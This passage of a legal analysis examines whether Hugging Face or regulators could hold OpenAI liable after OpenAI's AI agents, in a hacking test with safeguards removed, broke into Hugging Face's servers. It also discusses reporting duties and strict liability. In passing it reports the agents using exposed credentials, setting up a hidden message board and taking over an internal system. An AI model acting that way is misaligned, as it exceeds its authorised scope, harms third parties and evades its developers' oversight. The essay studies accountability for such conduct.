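To prove breach of duty, Hugging Face would focus on OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI might reply that other laboratories tested models in similar ways. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though few owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

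Causation is straightforward because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. But the agents got in by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems and using login credentials that its users had left exposed. A California jury could assign part of the blame to Hugging Face and reduce the damages it recovers in proportion.

**Recoverable loss** is the most doubtful element, because a court might treat Hugging Face's clean-up costs as pure economic loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face has a stronger case because the agents entered its own machines. It could argue that a compromised server is damaged property, though courts have not agreed on when interference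 with data counts as property damage.

The CFAA's civil section avoids this difficulty. A victim can sue if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year, including the costs of investigating, repairing and restoring systems. Hugging Face would easily pass that threshold and would have two years to sue.

The CFAA's civil section covers only conduct that violates the Act's criminal provisions. Hugging Face would have a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor, but it would still have to show that OpenAI intended the access. In 2001 Congress also barred suits under this section for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware, so the owner of a flawed router can't use the CFAA to sue the manufacturer over the flaw. OpenAI could argue that a complaint about its model's behavior is a complaint about software design. Hugging Face would answer that it objects to how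 OpenAI ran a test. I think Hugging Face's reading is better, but winning that point would not prove that OpenAI intended the access. The 2001 bar does not affect negligence claims under state law.

California's anti-hacking law may be the most useful statute for Hugging Face because it lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking and repairing it, with no $5,000 minimum. Like LASST, though, Hugging Face would have to show that the defendant acted "knowingly".

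### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Instead of going to court, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the complete records of what the agents had done, as part of what he called "radical transparency" (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). He also asked for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

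Four days later Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight the leading AI companies in court. That may be right, but a larger company might have made the same choice. The $100 million is probably far more than Hugging Face could prove it lost, and a trial would let OpenAI's lawyers question Hugging Face's staff about the company's own security. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers using its platform.

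Nvidia bought Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), so size is no longer an obstacle to suing OpenAI. But Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it, so it has even less reason to sue. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, and said that LASST had stepped in because the obvious claimant had not.

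Other victims may be no more willing to sue, since a business that has just learned of a break-in may not want its customers to read about it in court records. If the people with the strongest claims rarely sue, most enforcement will fall to state attorneys general, who depend less on victims' cooperation.

### What AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out the defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Without it, OpenAI might tell a jury that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face and that the company is no more responsible than a parent whose adult child robs a bank.

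LASST relies heavily on this law and argues that OpenAI was both developer and deployer "and it is thus responsible". That conclusion goes further than the law does. AB 316 removes one defense, but the claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The law also doesn't attribute the knowledge of a company's agents to the company, so it can't turn an unintended intrusion into a knowing one. It should help more in a negligence case, where the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company knew of the particular break-in.

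If the hospital sued in California, the billing company whose agent obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The company could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected the trick, or that most of the blame belongs to the attacker who wrote the invoice. The hospital would then have to show what precautions the company should have taken, much as it would have before AB 316.

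### Duties to report an incident

All these claims depend on someone discovering the intrusion. Ordinary data breach laws mainly require the organisation that held the data to notify people, but that organisation is the victim and may not know about the intrusion. Newer AI laws put duties on the developer.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
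| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

California's SB 53 does not fit an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face well. The law covers a loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator could argue that this second provision applies, because OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and took over an internal system, and the test was designed to provoke hacking of a practice target, not deception of OpenAI. OpenAI would have respectable arguments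 against this.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI was already selling one of the two models involved, but never meant to release the other, which did most of the damage.

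The deadlines also start only when a developer learns or decides that something reportable has happened. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, so a 15-day deadline would have started only then. A developer that never examined its records could leave an intrusion unreported for years without missing a deadline. A duty to search the records of any test that removes a model's safeguards would fix this. Anthropic used Claude to review its own records, which shows that such searches are feasible.

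### Whether developers should pay without fault

Courts impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for a few activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with explosives. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have proposed extending it to some AI harms, though neither state appears to have done so. The Rhode Island bill, S 358 of 2025, covers injuries that an AI model causes to people who were not using it. Broadly, the bill would make the developer liable if a human who behaved as the model did would have committed a tort, unless a user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

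That test would not depend on what OpenAI's employees knew about the July intrusion. A person who used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers would clearly have committed a tort, Hugging Face was not using the model, and no outside user took part in the attack. Paul Ohm's narrower proposal to the Senate covered only death and serious injury, so Hugging Face would have recovered nothing under it.

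The best argument for strict liability is that the developer controls nearly all the precautions. It decides whether to remove the model's safeguards, how to isolate the test and how closely to monitor it, while the victim typically doesn't know the test exists. The developer also holds the logs and staff messages that a victim needs to prove negligence, and California has not obtained what it wants from OpenAI even with subpoenas. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that the model carried out the intrusion and what losses resulted. Having to pay for every intrusion would also give the developer a reason to consider whether a risky test was worth running at all, a question courts seldom examine closely in negligence cases.

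Opponents of strict liability worry that if every accident in a test is expensive, a company may test less and release a model that it understands less well. Supporters reply that strict liability would normally apply after release as well, so a company that skipped its tests would pay later for whatever it had failed to discover. But the company would pay only if victims could trace the harm to its model, which criminals who misuse the model will try to prevent.

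Strict liability raises a more serious concern about disclosure, as the Hawley–Murphy bill does. If Anthropic had been automatically liable for every intrusion it found in its records, its lawyers might have advised against looking. Negligence law can also discourage disclosure, since LASST built much of its complaint from OpenAI's published technical report, but strict liability would make it more certain that developers pay for the intrusions they disclose. Legislators could reduce the problem by combining liability with a duty to search for and report intrusions, and by making the penalty for concealing an intrusion much larger than the compensation for one that the developer reports promptly.

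Small developers would also find the costs harder to bear. OpenAI can easily pay for a ruined server, but a start-up might need insurance that nobody will sell it at a reasonable price. Developers who publish their models would again be especially exposed to liability, because they cannot switch off the copies. Exempting small companies would help them at the expense of victims, who lose just as much when a small company developed the AI.

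These objections are much weaker for tests that a developer runs on its own systems. The developer has no customers to supervise and no downloaded copies to track down, and if it can't afford to compensate the victims of a hacking test, it can disconnect the machines before the test starts. A rule limited to such tests would have covered the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents while leaving open who should pay when a stranger misuses a published model. The rule would also need to cover economic loss explicitly. Otherwise, Hugging Face could establish liability and still not recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.
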